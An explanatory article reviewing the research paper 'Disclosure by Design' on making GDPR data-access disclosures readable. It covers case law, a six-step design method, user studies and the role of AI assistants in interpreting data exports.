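# "Disclosure by Design": making information disclosures support accountability

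## What organisations must disclose and what people receive

*Disclosure by Design* (2022) is a research paper by Chris Norval, Kristin Cornelius, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh about disclosures, the information that an organisation gives to a person, a regulator or another party, usually because a law requires it. The researchers argue that organisations should design disclosures like apps or websites, around what recipients need to find and understand. In their view, technology companies typically send "data dumps" instead, bundles of technical files that are of little use to non-experts.

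Norval, Cobbe and Singh worked on the paper in the Compliant & Accountable Systems group at the University of Cambridge, and Cornelius worked on it at the University of California, Irvine. Singh, a computer scientist who has also studied some law, leads the Cambridge group. According to the University of Cambridge's profile page *Jat Singh*, the group's work links technology, law and society, and it now operates from Cambridge and a research centre in Germany.

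### The duty in law

The paper's main case is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR puts its duties on the data controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Article 15 gives people a right of access. On request, the controller must confirm whether it processes data about the person, supply a copy, and state the purposes of the processing, the categories of data, the recipients, the planned storage period and, where the data came from someone else, the source. If the controller makes wholly automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, it must also provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". People can then check whether their data is correct and whether the controller may lawfully hold it, and ask for correction or deletion.

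The right of access is generous on paper. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which the national regulators sit, explains in its public summary *Right of access* (2025) that people don't have to give a reason for their request, that the first copy is free, and that they should receive the actual data, not only a summary. The controller has one month to reply and may take two more if the request is complex.

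Article 12(1) requires the controller to make the information "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible" and to write it in plain, clear language. As Norval and colleagues note, the GDPR prescribes no format or structure, so controllers have considerable latitude in how they do this. Article 20 creates a separate right to data portability, under which a person can obtain data in a structured, machine-readable format, for instance to move it to another service. A file that satisfies Article 20 may still fail to satisfy Article 12(1), because a format that programs read easily can be hard for people to understand.

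National regulators enforce these rules. Under Article 58 they can audit a controller, demand the data and information they need, issue reprimands, and approve codes of conduct for an industry. A breach of the transparency duties can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its global turnover, whichever is greater.

How much a controller must hand over was still in dispute when the paper came out. In December 2018 an Austrian applicant, F.F., sent an access request to CRIF, an agency that assesses people's creditworthiness for its clients. He asked for his data and for copies of the emails and database extracts containing it. CRIF sent him a summary list. The Austrian regulator found nothing wrong with that, so F.F. went to court. The Austrian court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) what "copy" means in Article 15.

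In *F.F. v Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (2023), case C-487/21, the CJEU held that a person must receive a "faithful and intelligible reproduction" of all their personal data. The Court relied on the ordinary meaning of "copy", a reproduction of an original, so a general description of the data or a list of its categories does not qualify. The right covers the data, not the documents themselves, but the controller must supply extracts or even whole documents where the person needs them to exercise their rights effectively. The Court said context is essential when the controller has generated data from other data and when an empty field reveals something about the person. Trade secrets and other people's privacy can limit what the controller releases, but they cannot justify refusing everything.

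The ruling strengthens the paper's legal footing, since a copy must now be intelligible. It also requires the copy to be complete, so a controller cannot replace the data with an attractive summary. Norval and colleagues had already called for organisations to keep supplying the raw data beside the readable version, so that experts can analyse it and check that the readable version hides nothing.

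The EDPB finished its *Guidelines 01/2022 on data subject rights* (2023) five weeks before the judgment. Under the guidelines, a controller may have to explain codes and other "raw data" so that the person can understand them. The standard depends partly on who that person is; a child may need more help. For large volumes of data, the EDPB favours a layered approach, in which the controller splits the information into levels instead of delivering it all together. The controller must be able to show that the layers help, and must provide all of them at once to anyone who prefers that. This is fairly close to what "Disclosure by Design" proposes.

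### From disclosure to accountability

"Disclosure by Design" treats disclosures as a means to accountability, a term it takes from earlier work by two of its authors. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) adapt their definition from the scholar Mark Bovens. Accountability is a relation between an actor, who must explain its conduct, and a forum, which can question the explanation, judge it and impose consequences. The forum may be a court, a regulator, a professional body, a parliament or a single person with a complaint. A court assigning liability will need different information from a person with a complaint, so the paper refers to "contextually appropriate" information and sets four tests for it.

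The examples of failure below come from data exports, the files that people receive after an access request or from a "download your data" tool. Norval and colleagues collected exports from 20 services. Pöhn and Gruschka examined exports from seven large services in *Qualitative In-Depth Analysis of GDPR Data Subject Access Requests and Responses* (2025).

| Test | Requirement | A disclosure that fails it |
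|---|---|---|
| Relevant | The information bears on the account that this forum is due | LinkedIn lists the advertisements a person clicked as times and ID numbers, which is no help to someone asking why they saw them |
| Accurate | It is correct, complete and representative | Microsoft's reply contained a file on app usage but nothing about the account or email |
| Proportionate | Its level of detail matches what the forum needs to know | One Amazon export ran to 15,906 files in 212 folders |
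| Comprehensible | The forum can understand it | A file from an exercise app gives "distance: 5008" and no unit |

Accuracy here means showing the data the organisation actually holds, even if that data is wrong. Amazon's shopping profile of one male user contained the words "female" and "shoes". An export that left this out would have been less accurate, and the user would have had no chance to object.

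The tests also conflict somewhat. The CJEU requires organisations to provide all the data, while proportionality counts against sending everything in the finest detail. Layering is the obvious way to satisfy both, since organisations can provide the full record beneath a less detailed layer that most people will find sufficient.

Disclosing too much can hide a troubling fact as effectively as leaving it out. To find such a fact in a large export, a reader has to open the right file among thousands, recognise a field by its technical name, and often match it with a record stored elsewhere, and many will give up. For example, Amazon's exports include a file called Digital.PrimeVideo.LocationData, which records where the user has been. One of the people in the study by Pöhn and Gruschka seldom used the app but still found around 20 entries per day, which suggests that Amazon's apps collect data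 even when nobody is using them. A person might want to challenge this practice, but the export has no main page to lead them to the file.

Cobbe and colleagues, following Stohl and others, call this the "transparency paradox". The opacity is strategic when an organisation buries information on purpose, and inadvertent when it has not considered what the recipient needs. The recipient is equally lost in either case, and usually cannot tell whether the opacity was deliberate.

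### The case against mandated disclosure

Some scholars doubt that better design can make disclosure work. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that mandated disclosure fails as a method of regulation. They say that people receive far too many disclosures to study them and lack the background to use what they read, and that attempts to simplify the text have not changed this. In *Seeing without knowing*, a 2018 article on the limits of transparency, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue that seeing inside a system does not amount to understanding it, let alone having power over it. They would rather "hold systems accountable by looking across them", which includes examining the people and institutions around the technology. Cobbe and colleagues quote this passage with approval.

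Norval and colleagues cite both works only in passing and do not argue with either by name, but they concede many of the same points. They write that transparency brings little benefit in itself and will not solve accountability problems alone. They also acknowledge that companies that depend on personal data arguably have no interest in explaining what they do with it, and that privacy policies show how an ineffective form of disclosure can become the accepted one.

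"Disclosure by Design" responds that much of the present failure lies in how organisations build disclosures. Designers can change this, and regulators can demand that they do, while habits are still forming. The paper also intends disclosures for readers other than individuals, including campaign groups and researchers, who can use them to put pressure on a company, and regulators, who can use them as evidence.

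The reply is more convincing for access requests than for the loan papers and consent forms that critics of disclosure often have in mind, because people who file access requests have chosen to ask and presumably have a question. It is much weaker for people who never ask. It also does not settle the point about power, since a person who learns from a clear page that a company has been guessing at her state of health may still need a regulator or court that is willing to act. Cobbe and colleagues themselves argue that explanations of machine-learning models often place an undue burden on the people subject to a decision, who must understand the model before they can contest the outcome. Their proposal, reviewability, relies on records of the whole decision process that courts and regulators can examine.

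### Asking, being answered, and reading the answer

Many people run into difficulty before they receive any data. In *Access Your Data... If You Can*, Löbel, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) looked for dark patterns, meaning interface designs that steer people away from what they want or have a right to do. From the 500 most popular websites on a standard ranking, they kept the 166 on which they could open an account in English without a verified phone number, leaving out sites that shared another site's accounts. They then looked for a way to submit an access request on each site itself. They found at least one dark pattern on 113 sites (68%), and 238 in total. A recurring one was the "dead end", where the route towards a request leads nowhere.

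The researchers say they often could not tell deliberate obstruction from a programming error. They also did their fieldwork before February 2024, when a ban on such designs in the EU's Digital Services Act began to apply, so some of these sites may have improved since. They studied only how people make requests. To spare the website operators work, they left confirmation emails unanswered, so they never saw what a completed request would have produced.

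The worst figures on responses to access requests come from noyb, a privacy campaign group that brings legal complaints under the GDPR. Its *Digital Omnibus reality check* (2026) covers 121 access requests connected with the group's own cases since 2018, counting no more than two per company. Only 16.5% (about 20 requests) had received a satisfactory reply, while 53.7% had received an incomplete one and almost 30% none at all. These figures are not representative of access requests in general, because a legal campaign group mostly takes up cases in which something has gone wrong. noyb also published them to oppose a proposed restriction of the right of access. However, it fairly points out that its complainants had lawyers and could send repeated reminders, and that people without that support would probably have fared worse.

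Regulators have reported better compliance. For the EDPB's *2024 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2025), 30 national and regional authorities contacted 13,893 controllers and received 1,185 replies to a questionnaire. About two thirds of the authorities rated compliance from average to high, and ten found the results too varied or too few to rate. These ratings probably overstate compliance, because they rest largely on what organisations reported about themselves, in many cases voluntarily, and the EDPB lists fear of an investigation among the possible reasons for not replying. The regulators' and noyb's figures can both be right, since noyb was counting failures in disputed cases, whereas the authorities were mostly looking at procedures as controllers described them.

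According to the regulators' report, some controllers search only their most commonly used databases, or send everyone a pre-defined set of data. Others neither tailor the information to the person asking nor name the actual recipients of the data. Some do better, and explain the data they send or enclose a list of what each document contains. Around 74% of respondents said they had received ten requests or fewer in 2023, so few that the authorities suspected many organisations of not recognising access requests. If the figure is even roughly right, few people use the right of access, which gives some support to sceptics of disclosure. Eleven authorities opened new formal investigations as part of the exercise. In 2026 the board turned to how organisations inform people about processing in the first place, with 25 authorities taking part, as Digital Watch reported in *EU watchdogs launch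 GDPR transparency sweep*.

The largest online services usually answer requests for personal data. Pöhn and Gruschka requested data from Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and WhatsApp for two people who had used their accounts for years, and compared the exports from November 2023 with those from November 2018. They judged the process satisfactory for every service except Microsoft, where the request form was hard to find, authentication codes never arrived, and only one of the two users obtained an export. No service met every requirement of the GDPR.

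Some exports became easier to read over the five years. WhatsApp, for example, moved to web pages that a person can click through. The comparison also revealed omissions that nobody could have noticed in 2018. Amazon's 2023 export contained 44 new files with data from 2018 or earlier, which Amazon apparently already held but had not disclosed, and Apple's export showed the same problem. Recipients have no independent list of what a company holds, so they may be unable to tell when an export is incomplete.

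Understandability varied most. Pöhn and Gruschka rated Facebook, LinkedIn and WhatsApp as understandable, Google as partly understandable, and Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as not understandable. These ratings depend heavily on file format, because the researchers counted web pages as understandable but a common data-exchange format as only machine-readable. LinkedIn was rated understandable even though it sent only spreadsheet-style files, with no navigation help and no version made for human readers. The two researchers did not test the exports with ordinary users. *Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer* (2026) used surveys with 400 participants to study exports from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, and found them substantially less comprehensible than the GDPR requires.

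## Turning a data export into a readable disclosure, step by step

To show that better disclosures are feasible, Norval and colleagues built one using Document Engineering, a method that Robert Glushko and Tim McGrath set out in a 2005 book of the same name. The method comes from business computing. Suppose a company receives invoices from fifty suppliers, each with its own layout. An analyst finds the elements the invoices share, such as a buyer, a price and a due date, and defines a common model that every supplier's software can use. The analyst normally turns documents written for people into a structure that machines can process.

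Norval and colleagues went in the opposite direction, from technical files to a document for people, but kept the six steps in their original order. They present the method as one promising option and let designers choose their own technique for the visual design. They did not build a second interface by another method, so their work cannot show how much the six steps add to what any careful design process would achieve.

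### The six steps

The example is an imagined mobile app that records runs and bike rides and plays music during them. It collects fitness, location and listening data, guesses at users' shopping and eating preferences and their physical and mental well-being, and targets advertising accordingly. To keep the example realistic, the researchers used 20 popular services for a while, then based it on the data exports they collected from them. Some of the services matched the app's functions, and others, such as news and food delivery, gave a broader view. The researchers do not claim the sample is representative.

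| Step | What goes in | What comes out | How a failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Contexts of use | Likely recipients, their questions, the legal duties | A list of requirements | The pages answer questions that recipients do not have |
| 2. Data processes and patterns | Existing disclosures and knowledge of the organisation's data | Categories of data and ways to group them | Data that the organisation holds has no place in the disclosure |
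| 3. Document analysis | The files themselves | A list of obstacles to understanding | Codes and numbers without units survive into the new pages |
| 4. Component assembly | The categories and the obstacles | Prototype components, each a group of data that belongs together | A person must combine two pages to understand one event |
| 5. Document assembly | The components | A model of the whole document, with navigation | People cannot find a component that exists |
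| 6. Implementation | The document model | A working disclosure that people can save | Pages fail offline, or fall behind changes in the app |

In step 1, the designers decide whom the disclosure is for. Norval and colleagues chose the app's users, because individuals hold the right of access and often have less expertise to draw on than other recipients. They took their requirements from the GDPR and the four tests of contextually appropriate information. They don't describe consulting users at this stage, which is a weakness because the method depends on recipients' needs.

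For step 2, the researchers sorted the contents of the 20 disclosures into 16 categories. These include obvious ones, such as user details, purchases and search history, and others that people may be less prepared for, such as inferences about them, usage logs and device information. A designer can check a draft against the list. For example, every exercise app in the sample disclosed user details, activity data, locations and device information, so if the draft for a new exercise app has no device information, someone should ask why. However, the researchers compiled the list from what companies sent, so it will lack anything that all 20 withheld. An organisation can avoid this problem by starting from its own databases.

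In step 3, the researchers read the files more closely. A few organisations had sent web pages, but most had sent structured data files full of database keys and scrambled values. Related facts were often in separate files. The researchers also compared each disclosure with the service's app to see where they described the same thing differently.

In step 4, the designers decide which data belongs together and how to show it. The researchers joined exercise summaries to location data, drew routes on a map, plotted pace over time and added short notes on how the company used the data. They prototyped only three components, covering user details, activity data and advertising, so the example gives little guidance on categories such as private messages, which also contain other people's data. A real organisation would have to cover every category that applies to it.

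In step 5, the researchers gave each component its own page and linked the pages through a menu. They chose web pages because these work on most devices and allow interaction. Step 6 is deployment. People must be able to download all the files and open them offline, but an organisation may also offer an online version in its app. The designers then revise the disclosure as the app, the law and people's needs change.

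### One record, before and after

The following example is invented, in the style of the files the researchers received. One file in an exercise app's export contains the values start 1650700800, duration 1800 and distance 5008. A second file contains the GPS points, each with a time, latitude and longitude.

| In the export | In the readable disclosure | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| start 1650700800 | 23 April 2022, 08:00 UTC | Conversion |
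| duration 1800 | 30 minutes | Conversion, if the value is in seconds |
| distance 5008 | 5.0 km | Assumption that the unit is metres |
| duration and distance together | About 5:59 per km | Calculation that depends on the same assumption |
| GPS points in another file | A route on a map | Join |
| Nothing | "Run" | Assumption about the type of exercise |

The start time is a UNIX timestamp, which counts the seconds since the beginning of 1970. Readers can tell that the value is in seconds, because reading it as milliseconds would put the run in January 1970. A helpful disclosure would also give the local time, which was 09:00 for a runner in London.

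Joining the two files requires a link between them, and a shared session number is the safest. Without one, the designer can match records by time, selecting the GPS points recorded between 08:00 and 08:30 and adding the songs played in that half hour. This fails if two devices record at once or one clock is wrong.

The distance is harder to interpret. If 5008 means metres, the pace is 1800 ÷ 5.008, or about 5:59 per kilometre. If it means yards, the person covered 4.6 km at about 6:33 per kilometre. Both are ordinary running paces, so the pace does not show which unit is right. Adding up the distances between the GPS points would give an approximate total, which would probably identify the unit. Only the organisation can confirm the unit, whether the 30 minutes include pauses, and whether this was a run at all. It would also have to disclose whether it used the record to guess at the person's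 health and choose advertisements, which may matter more than the pace to someone who wants to hold it to account.

### Design choices and their risks

It seems sensible for an organisation to borrow its app's navigation where the app and the disclosure cover the same subjects, and to build the remaining pages around the questions people are likely to ask. Several people in the paper's user study asked for a familiar design, and most companies already have one, so reusing it is cheap. But Norval and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily. An exercise app, for example, has screens for routes and playlists because customers want them, but it may have no screen showing the advertising groups it has assigned them to.

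The level of detail matters too. A line saying the company holds "exercise locations" is accurate and easy to read, but a map showing that every run begins at the person's front door is far more informative. Nobody wants to inspect thousands of points one by one, so layering makes sense here as well, provided the top layer mentions the sensitive facts.

A polished disclosure can also mislead. The exercise app could open with a cheerful summary of personal records and favourite songs, and put its guesses about mental well-being three menus down under "personalisation". Every fact would be there, but most people would leave without seeing the one they would have objected to. Norval and colleagues compare this risk to dark patterns. They also cite the scholar Johanna Drucker, who argues that visual forms carry assumptions about knowledge. A table, for instance, can make its categories look fixed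 and natural. Similarly, the clean line on the map above hides the error in each GPS point.

The main reason for supplying the raw data with the interface is that an expert can then count the records in both and recalculate the totals. This check works only if someone does it, and it cannot reveal data missing from both versions, such as the records that Pöhn and Gruschka found Amazon and Apple had left out in 2018.

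### Asking the recipients first

Norval and colleagues used rapid prototyping, in which designers quickly build a rough version and improve it. They mention co-design, in which future users help create the design, as an alternative. Veys, Serrano and colleagues had already tried co-design with 42 people in the United States in *Pursuing Usable and Useful Data Downloads Under GDPR/CCPA Access Rights via Co-Design* (2021). They held 12 online focus groups, two each for Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify, Uber and YouTube, and each participant brought their own export from their group's company.

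Sessions lasted 75 minutes. Participants explored their files freely and then searched them for particular items, such as a deleted message or the time of a purchase. After discussing the experience and marking the categories that interested them, they looked at examples of data visualisation and sketched the tool they would like.

Half of the participants wanted an overview with the option of going deeper, and 17 stressed the need for filters. Nine sketches included a map, usually alongside other information such as friends or search history. Ten people wanted to see what the company had inferred about them or how it had made those inferences. Seventeen thought information was missing from their files. Veys and colleagues concluded that tools should organise, filter and summarise the data, and let people correct or delete it on the spot. People could then use the disclosure to exercise their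 other rights.

Much of this supports the choices in the later prototype, particularly the map and the joined records. Some of the agreement may be artificial, since 30 participants combined several types of data in their sketches after the researchers had asked them to look for examples of such combinations. The participants were also fairly young and educated, and the study probably excluded people with visual impairments. The study may also understate how hard exports are to explore. Half of the participants found theirs easy to explore overall, but the researchers had chosen web pages over technical formats where possible and had limited the Amazon and Google exports to a few kinds of data.

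Co-design reveals what people want to know, which Norval and colleagues had to assume in step 1. But people cannot easily ask for data they do not know exists, and a sketch cannot show whether the finished tool would work. The two approaches complement each other, so a designer could use focus groups to set the requirements, then build prototypes and take them back to the same people.

### Who should build the interface

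The organisation knows what its fields mean and can connect the disclosure to its systems for correcting and deleting data, but it may prefer to keep people uninformed. Veys and colleagues therefore see a role for privacy groups and other third parties, who could combine data from several companies and highlight practices that a company would rather play down.

Outsiders have to work out each company's data structure themselves, from few examples, because real exports are too private to publish. Leschke, Pöhn and Pallas (2024), in *How to Drill Into Silos*, tried to help by opening accounts solely for research, using them, and requesting the resulting data. Their public collection covers two users and five services, which is enough to start building a tool but hardly enough to test it.

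AI assistants could take over much of this work. They can open a raw export, write code that converts the timestamps, and match records across files. They may also recognise fields that people don't understand. Veys and colleagues could not interpret an Uber column named "horizontal accuracy" with values such as 30 and 10. This is the standard term in phone software for the estimated error of a location in metres, so a current assistant would probably interpret it correctly. If assistants can explain the files to recipients, a company might argue that it doesn't need to design its disclosures.

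An experiment in *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives this argument some support. Fifteen people used AI agents to process their exports from Amazon, Google and X, after obscuring sensitive details. The agents tried to pick out each person's later Amazon purchases from a list that included 40 decoys. Their top five picks included at least one real purchase in 86.6% of trials with Amazon data alone, and in 90.0% when they also had Google data. Agents can evidently find useful patterns across companies' files, but the experiment measured predictions and recommendations, and did not test whether the participants understood their data any better.

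Christmann and Weikum (2025), in *Recursive Question Understanding for Complex Question Answering over Heterogeneous Personal Data*, came closer to the purpose of a disclosure. Twenty students asked their own questions about their own exports and judged about 28% of the answers fully correct. This figure is a poor guide to today's best assistants, because the system used small models running offline on the students' laptops. The system also showed the records behind each answer so that students could check them, a feature worth copying.

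In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), a columnist asked ChatGPT Health to grade their heart health and received an F, although their doctor considered the risk of a heart attack very low. Repeating the request produced grades from F to B, a variation OpenAI said it could not reproduce. The columnist's resting heart rate had also shifted with each new watch, which suggests that the devices measured it differently, but the assistant treated the shifts as changes in health. It was more useful for drawing charts and answering narrow questions. This was one person's trial of an early product, and grading someone's health is harder than explaining a file. Still, the mistake about the watches resembles the missing-unit problem, because a reader cannot tell from the numbers alone how the company produced them.

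A good assistant would notice such gaps and ask about them. *RADAR* (2025), a test of language models on tables, found that the leading models of the time did much worse when the tables contained missing values, outliers or inconsistencies. Newer models should do better, but there is little evidence on personal data. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar (2026), in *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?*, reviewed eight sets of test questions and found that only 0.2% of the questions they categorised were about data quality. Most of the tests also allowed only one exchange, so an assistant could not ask what a value meant.

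Privacy is another problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a person who gives several exports to one AI company lets it see more than any of the original services could. They expect models that run on people's own devices to solve this eventually.

AI assistants can increasingly handle the conversions and joins, which weakens the case for making every organisation build an elaborate interface. But they cannot supply a unit, purpose or inference that the organisation has left out, and the GDPR still requires the data controller to make the disclosure intelligible. At a minimum, the organisation could follow the advice of Veys and colleagues and include a file that describes the export's structure, explains the technical fields, and states what is missing and why. The file would help people who read the export themselves and give third-party tools and AI assistants facts they would otherwise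 have to guess.

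## Testing whether a disclosure informs people

Norval and colleagues tested their exercise-app disclosure on 123 people in the UK, recruited through Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people for small online tasks. Each person used two versions, which held the same information and differed only in presentation. The engineered interface had sections for the user's account, activities and advertising profile. The control combined files like those that real companies had sent the researchers.

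### The 2022 user study

Participants read a description of the app and imagined that they had asked it for their data. Half, chosen at random, saw the engineered version first, and the rest saw the control first. They had to find the date on which they had accepted the terms of service, the distance of a particular run, and the reason they had seen a particular advertisement. After each question they said whether they were "very certain", "uncertain" or couldn't answer. They then rated the version on the System Usability Scale (SUS), a standard ten-statement questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, and repeated the process with the other version. The researchers explained how and why they had designed the two versions only at the end, because participants who know what result researchers hope for tend to respond in ways that support it.

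A System Usability Scale (SUS) score is not a percentage. Norval and colleagues cite earlier research in which systems that people called "poor" averaged 35.7, "okay" ones 50.9 and "good" ones 71.4.

| Median result | Control | Engineered |
|---|---|---|
| SUS, all ratings | 25 | 87.5 |
| SUS, first version seen only | 32.5 | 80 |
| SUS, first version seen, people with little or no technical knowledge (40) | 25 | 72.5 |
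| SUS, first version seen, people with advanced or expert knowledge (32) | 43.75 | 80 |
| Questions answered out of three, first version seen | 2 | 3 |
| Questions answered "very certain", first version seen | 1 | 3 |

When asked directly, 98% of people preferred the engineered version. The fairest comparison uses only people's ratings of the first version they saw, where the gap was 47.5 points. Across all ratings it was 62.5 points, probably because people who had used both versions judged each against the other. Technical knowledge helped people with the control, but even the experts rated it below "okay". People could still typically answer two of the three questions with the control, but they were sure of only one.

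The researchers also asked people to rank eight reasons for requesting their data. Most people (64.2%) ranked checking that the company stored no unwanted data in their top three, and 49.6% ranked concern about or distrust of the organisation there. Only 13.8% put moving data to another service in their top three, and 9.8% put keeping an archive there, although technical files suit these two purposes best. Twenty-two people (18%) had requested their data from an organisation before.

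### Confidence and correct answers

Norval and colleagues measured how confident participants felt in their answers but did not report how many answers were correct. They explain that a disclosure is meant to inform, and that asking about certainty separates confident answers from guesses. Confidence matters because someone who finds the right date but doesn't trust it is unlikely to use it in a complaint. But people can be certain and wrong. If the engineered page had shown a run in kilometres when the app had recorded yards, participants would presumably have been just as sure of the distance. The paper's conclusion that designed disclosures can be "more easily understood" therefore goes further than its evidence. All three questions could have had a right answer, so the researchers could easily have marked the responses as well.

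A smaller study of a different kind of disclosure did check whether people's answers were correct. Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, describe a dashboard for staff at the bank BNP Paribas who review AI models before the bank uses them. Ten people answered six factual questions about a model's test results from the raw files, and six matching questions from the dashboard. They got more facts right with the dashboard, and the average time fell from 56 seconds to 30. Everyone used the two formats in the same order, which may have affected the results, and most participants were research staff, not the compliance reviewers the tool is for. The study also found a flaw in the dashboard, which combines several tests into one score for each requirement without showing how many tests were included. Asking people how confident they felt would probably have missed this flaw, because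 a single clear score gives them little reason for doubt.

Norval and colleagues built the engineered interface and chose the questions, one for each of its three sections, so everyone was looking for something the designers had planned for. Real recipients will sometimes want something else. Checking for unwanted data, the most popular reason for a request, would have been a much harder test, because a person has to look through all the data and decide whether the company should have it.

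The control was also weak, because almost any tidy web page would look good beside database keys and timestamps. The study tested no other new design, so the gain may have had little to do with Document Engineering itself. A useful third version would have kept the original tables but converted the dates, added units and given each column a plain heading. If people had rated it nearly as highly as the redesign, the maps and joined records would have added little.

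The prototype also covered only three kinds of data, whereas a real export may cover a dozen or more. That would make it harder both to find the right page and to search the raw files, and it isn't obvious which would be affected more. Participants were reading invented data rather than their own, but some still reacted strongly. They called the amount of it "spooky" and "invasive", and one wrote, "I'm not getting an Apple Watch for sure". Norval and colleagues take such comments as a sign that the disclosure was working. The comments do suggest that a readable page can make people think about what companies collect, but a remark in a survey is weak evidence of what someone will later buy.

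The researchers describe the study as illustrative. They acknowledge that their self-selected participants are probably unrepresentative, and that more complex information, such as the details of a machine-learning model, may be harder to present this way. These limitations do not cast doubt on the main result, because the difference in usability is very large and holds for both experts and non-experts, but it is still unknown how much more people actually learned.

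### People reading their own data

In *Human-GDPR Interaction*, Bowyer, Holt and colleagues (2022) followed people through access requests to companies they used. They recruited eleven people through contacts at Newcastle University, and ten finished. The researchers interviewed each person three times, first to choose the companies, then to read the privacy policies and send the requests, and finally to go through the replies for about two hours.

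Of 40 requests, 32 produced at least some data, and the participants judged all 32 replies incomplete. They had begun with specific hopes, such as seeing what a company had inferred about them or finding patterns in their shopping. Of these hopes, 54% were not met at all and only 22% were fully met. Participants most wanted the data that companies had derived about them. They considered it valuable in 82% of cases but received it in only 39%. They received information on how companies had used, stored and shared their data in 4% of cases.

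The data that did arrive was often hard to use. One internet provider sent a participant a Word document full of screenshots from its internal system. Another participant compared the experience to "being given the bricks to a house" without being told how they fit together. Participants' trust in the company fell in 52% of cases and rose in 14%. Those whose trust rose mentioned quick replies, clear data and helpful staff, so a good disclosure may have some commercial benefit for a company.

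The participants were researchers or students who were comfortable with computers, and Bowyer and colleagues coached them and gave them a detailed request letter. Most people would probably have managed less on their own. The judgements of completeness are less certain, because participants relied partly on privacy policies, which describe what a company may collect from its customers in general. If an item was missing, the company could have withheld it or never had it. The study did not compare designs, but its results suggest a limit to what design can do. A better layout would have helped the person with the bricks, but not the people whose replies left out the inferences they had asked about.

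In *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access*, Borem, Pan and colleagues (2024) examine in more detail which questions an export can answer. They asked 33 people to write down questions before exploring their own exports from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. The participants then opened the files in a web tool built for the study, marked passages they found confusing, creepy, interesting or surprising, and returned to their questions.

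People who wanted to know whether a certain kind of record existed, such as a record of their location, usually found out. Participants answered only 7 of 30 questions about their own habits and history. They answered none of the eight questions about totals, such as the hours someone had spent on Facebook. An interface or an AI assistant could solve much of this by adding up the records. Participants considered 59 of the 93 questions about the company to be answered, but 10 of the 15 about its business practices remained open.

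Borem and colleagues may have counted too many questions as answered, because they relied on what participants told them. Two Google users wondered whether they could delete their data. After looking through their exports, one decided they "absolutely" could and the other that it didn't seem possible. The study would count a confident mistake as an answer, much as the 2022 study would.

After exploring the files, participants wrote 115 new questions. Only six were about themselves, compared with 30 of the 182 they had started with. They now wanted to know how the company used the data, how to delete it, and whether it was safe. One person had found a file with a count of every emoji they had used on Facebook and could not see why the company kept it. A designer who had only asked people for their questions before they saw the files would have missed many of these.

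The sample was mostly young, white and male, and some participants may have invented questions because the task required questions. The study also caused some of the gaps that participants noticed. To keep the files manageable, the researchers had told them to leave out photos, videos and Spotify's extended listening history, and two then complained that their listening history was incomplete.

### Short or complete

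*Setting the Course but Forgetting to Steer*, by Karnam, Dash and colleagues, examines whether the GDPR's requirements are compatible with each other. The researchers surveyed 100 people in each of Germany, France, Italy and Spain about what the wording of Article 12 meant to them. People took "concise" to mean that the important data should come first, with summaries and a clear structure. They took "transparent" to mean that the company should disclose everything it had collected, and some also expected it to explain how and why it used the data. The researchers conclude that no single presentation can fully satisfy both demands, and they found the same tension in the regulators' guidance.

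Survey participants then saw anonymised extracts from Instagram, TikTok and YouTube exports and ranked the three. Instagram's export came first on all four requirements tested: 63% chose it as the most intelligible, 55% as the clearest in language, 46% as the most transparent and 43% as the most concise. A ranking cannot show whether any of the exports is good enough, since a person who finds all three baffling still has to put one first. The rankings therefore give only limited support to the paper's conclusion that the exports fall substantially short of the GDPR's standard. The contents of the exports are stronger evidence, because none of the three included a guide to its files, or properly explained why the company collected the data, how long it would keep it and who else received it.

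Karnam and colleagues next tried to improve the extracts. They gave the survey responses and the regulators' guidance to a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which summarised them and suggested what each category of data should contain. Three of the researchers reviewed the suggestions and changed 20 of the 85 fields. A separate group of 200 people then compared the redesign with the best existing version on each of the four requirements, in 13 categories of data.

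A majority preferred the redesign in 44 of the 52 comparisons. It won all 13 categories for plain language and for intelligibility, 11 for transparency, but only 7 for conciseness. One of the categories it lost on transparency covered the details that apps store to fill in forms. Nearly 93% chose Instagram's version there, which listed more sensitive information.

These results are harder to interpret than those of the 2022 study because the two versions did not contain the same information. In the watch history example, the redesign adds how long the person watched, what percentage of the video they saw, and which device and type of network they used. It drops YouTube's note explaining which setting caused YouTube to save the record and where to change it. Some people may have preferred the redesign because it contained more information, not because it was clearer. The missing note is probably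 more useful than the percentage to anyone who wants to stop the collection. The survey also asked only which version people thought was better, so it doesn't show whether they understood either one.

The researchers built a browser extension called Know Your Data so that everyone would not have to accept the same compromise. It requests and downloads a person's data export and displays it in three views: a concise view with charts and summaries, a raw view with the platform's data in simpler wording, and a transparency view that explains each field. These views put into practice the layered approach that regulators recommend. The data stays on the person's device.

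The design drew on a survey of 120 people about what they wanted from their exports. In nearly three quarters of the 1,569 responses, people asked for overall insights, such as which videos they had watched most. Another 17.5% of responses were about why the company collected the data, how long it kept the data, and access to and control over the data. The extension covers some of these topics using the platforms' privacy pages, which describe a company's general practice and may not show what happened to one person's data. Karnam and colleagues measured how much processing power the extension uses but report no test of the finished tool with users, so it is unclear whether people would open the transparency view or stop at the charts.

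### Checking an export against a known record

Pöhn and Gruschka had to compare exports five years apart to find omissions. Karnam and colleagues used a quicker method. They created accounts, had bots use them, and logged what the bots did. Between October and December 2024, the bots completed nearly 30 browsing sessions on each platform, watching 20 to 25 short videos per session and liking some at random. The researchers then requested the accounts' data and compared it with their log.

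TikTok's export contained everything in the log, and YouTube's contained 99.5% of it. Instagram's included everything the bots had watched on the home feed but none of the videos they had watched in Reels, its short-video feed. The export did include the bots' likes on those videos.

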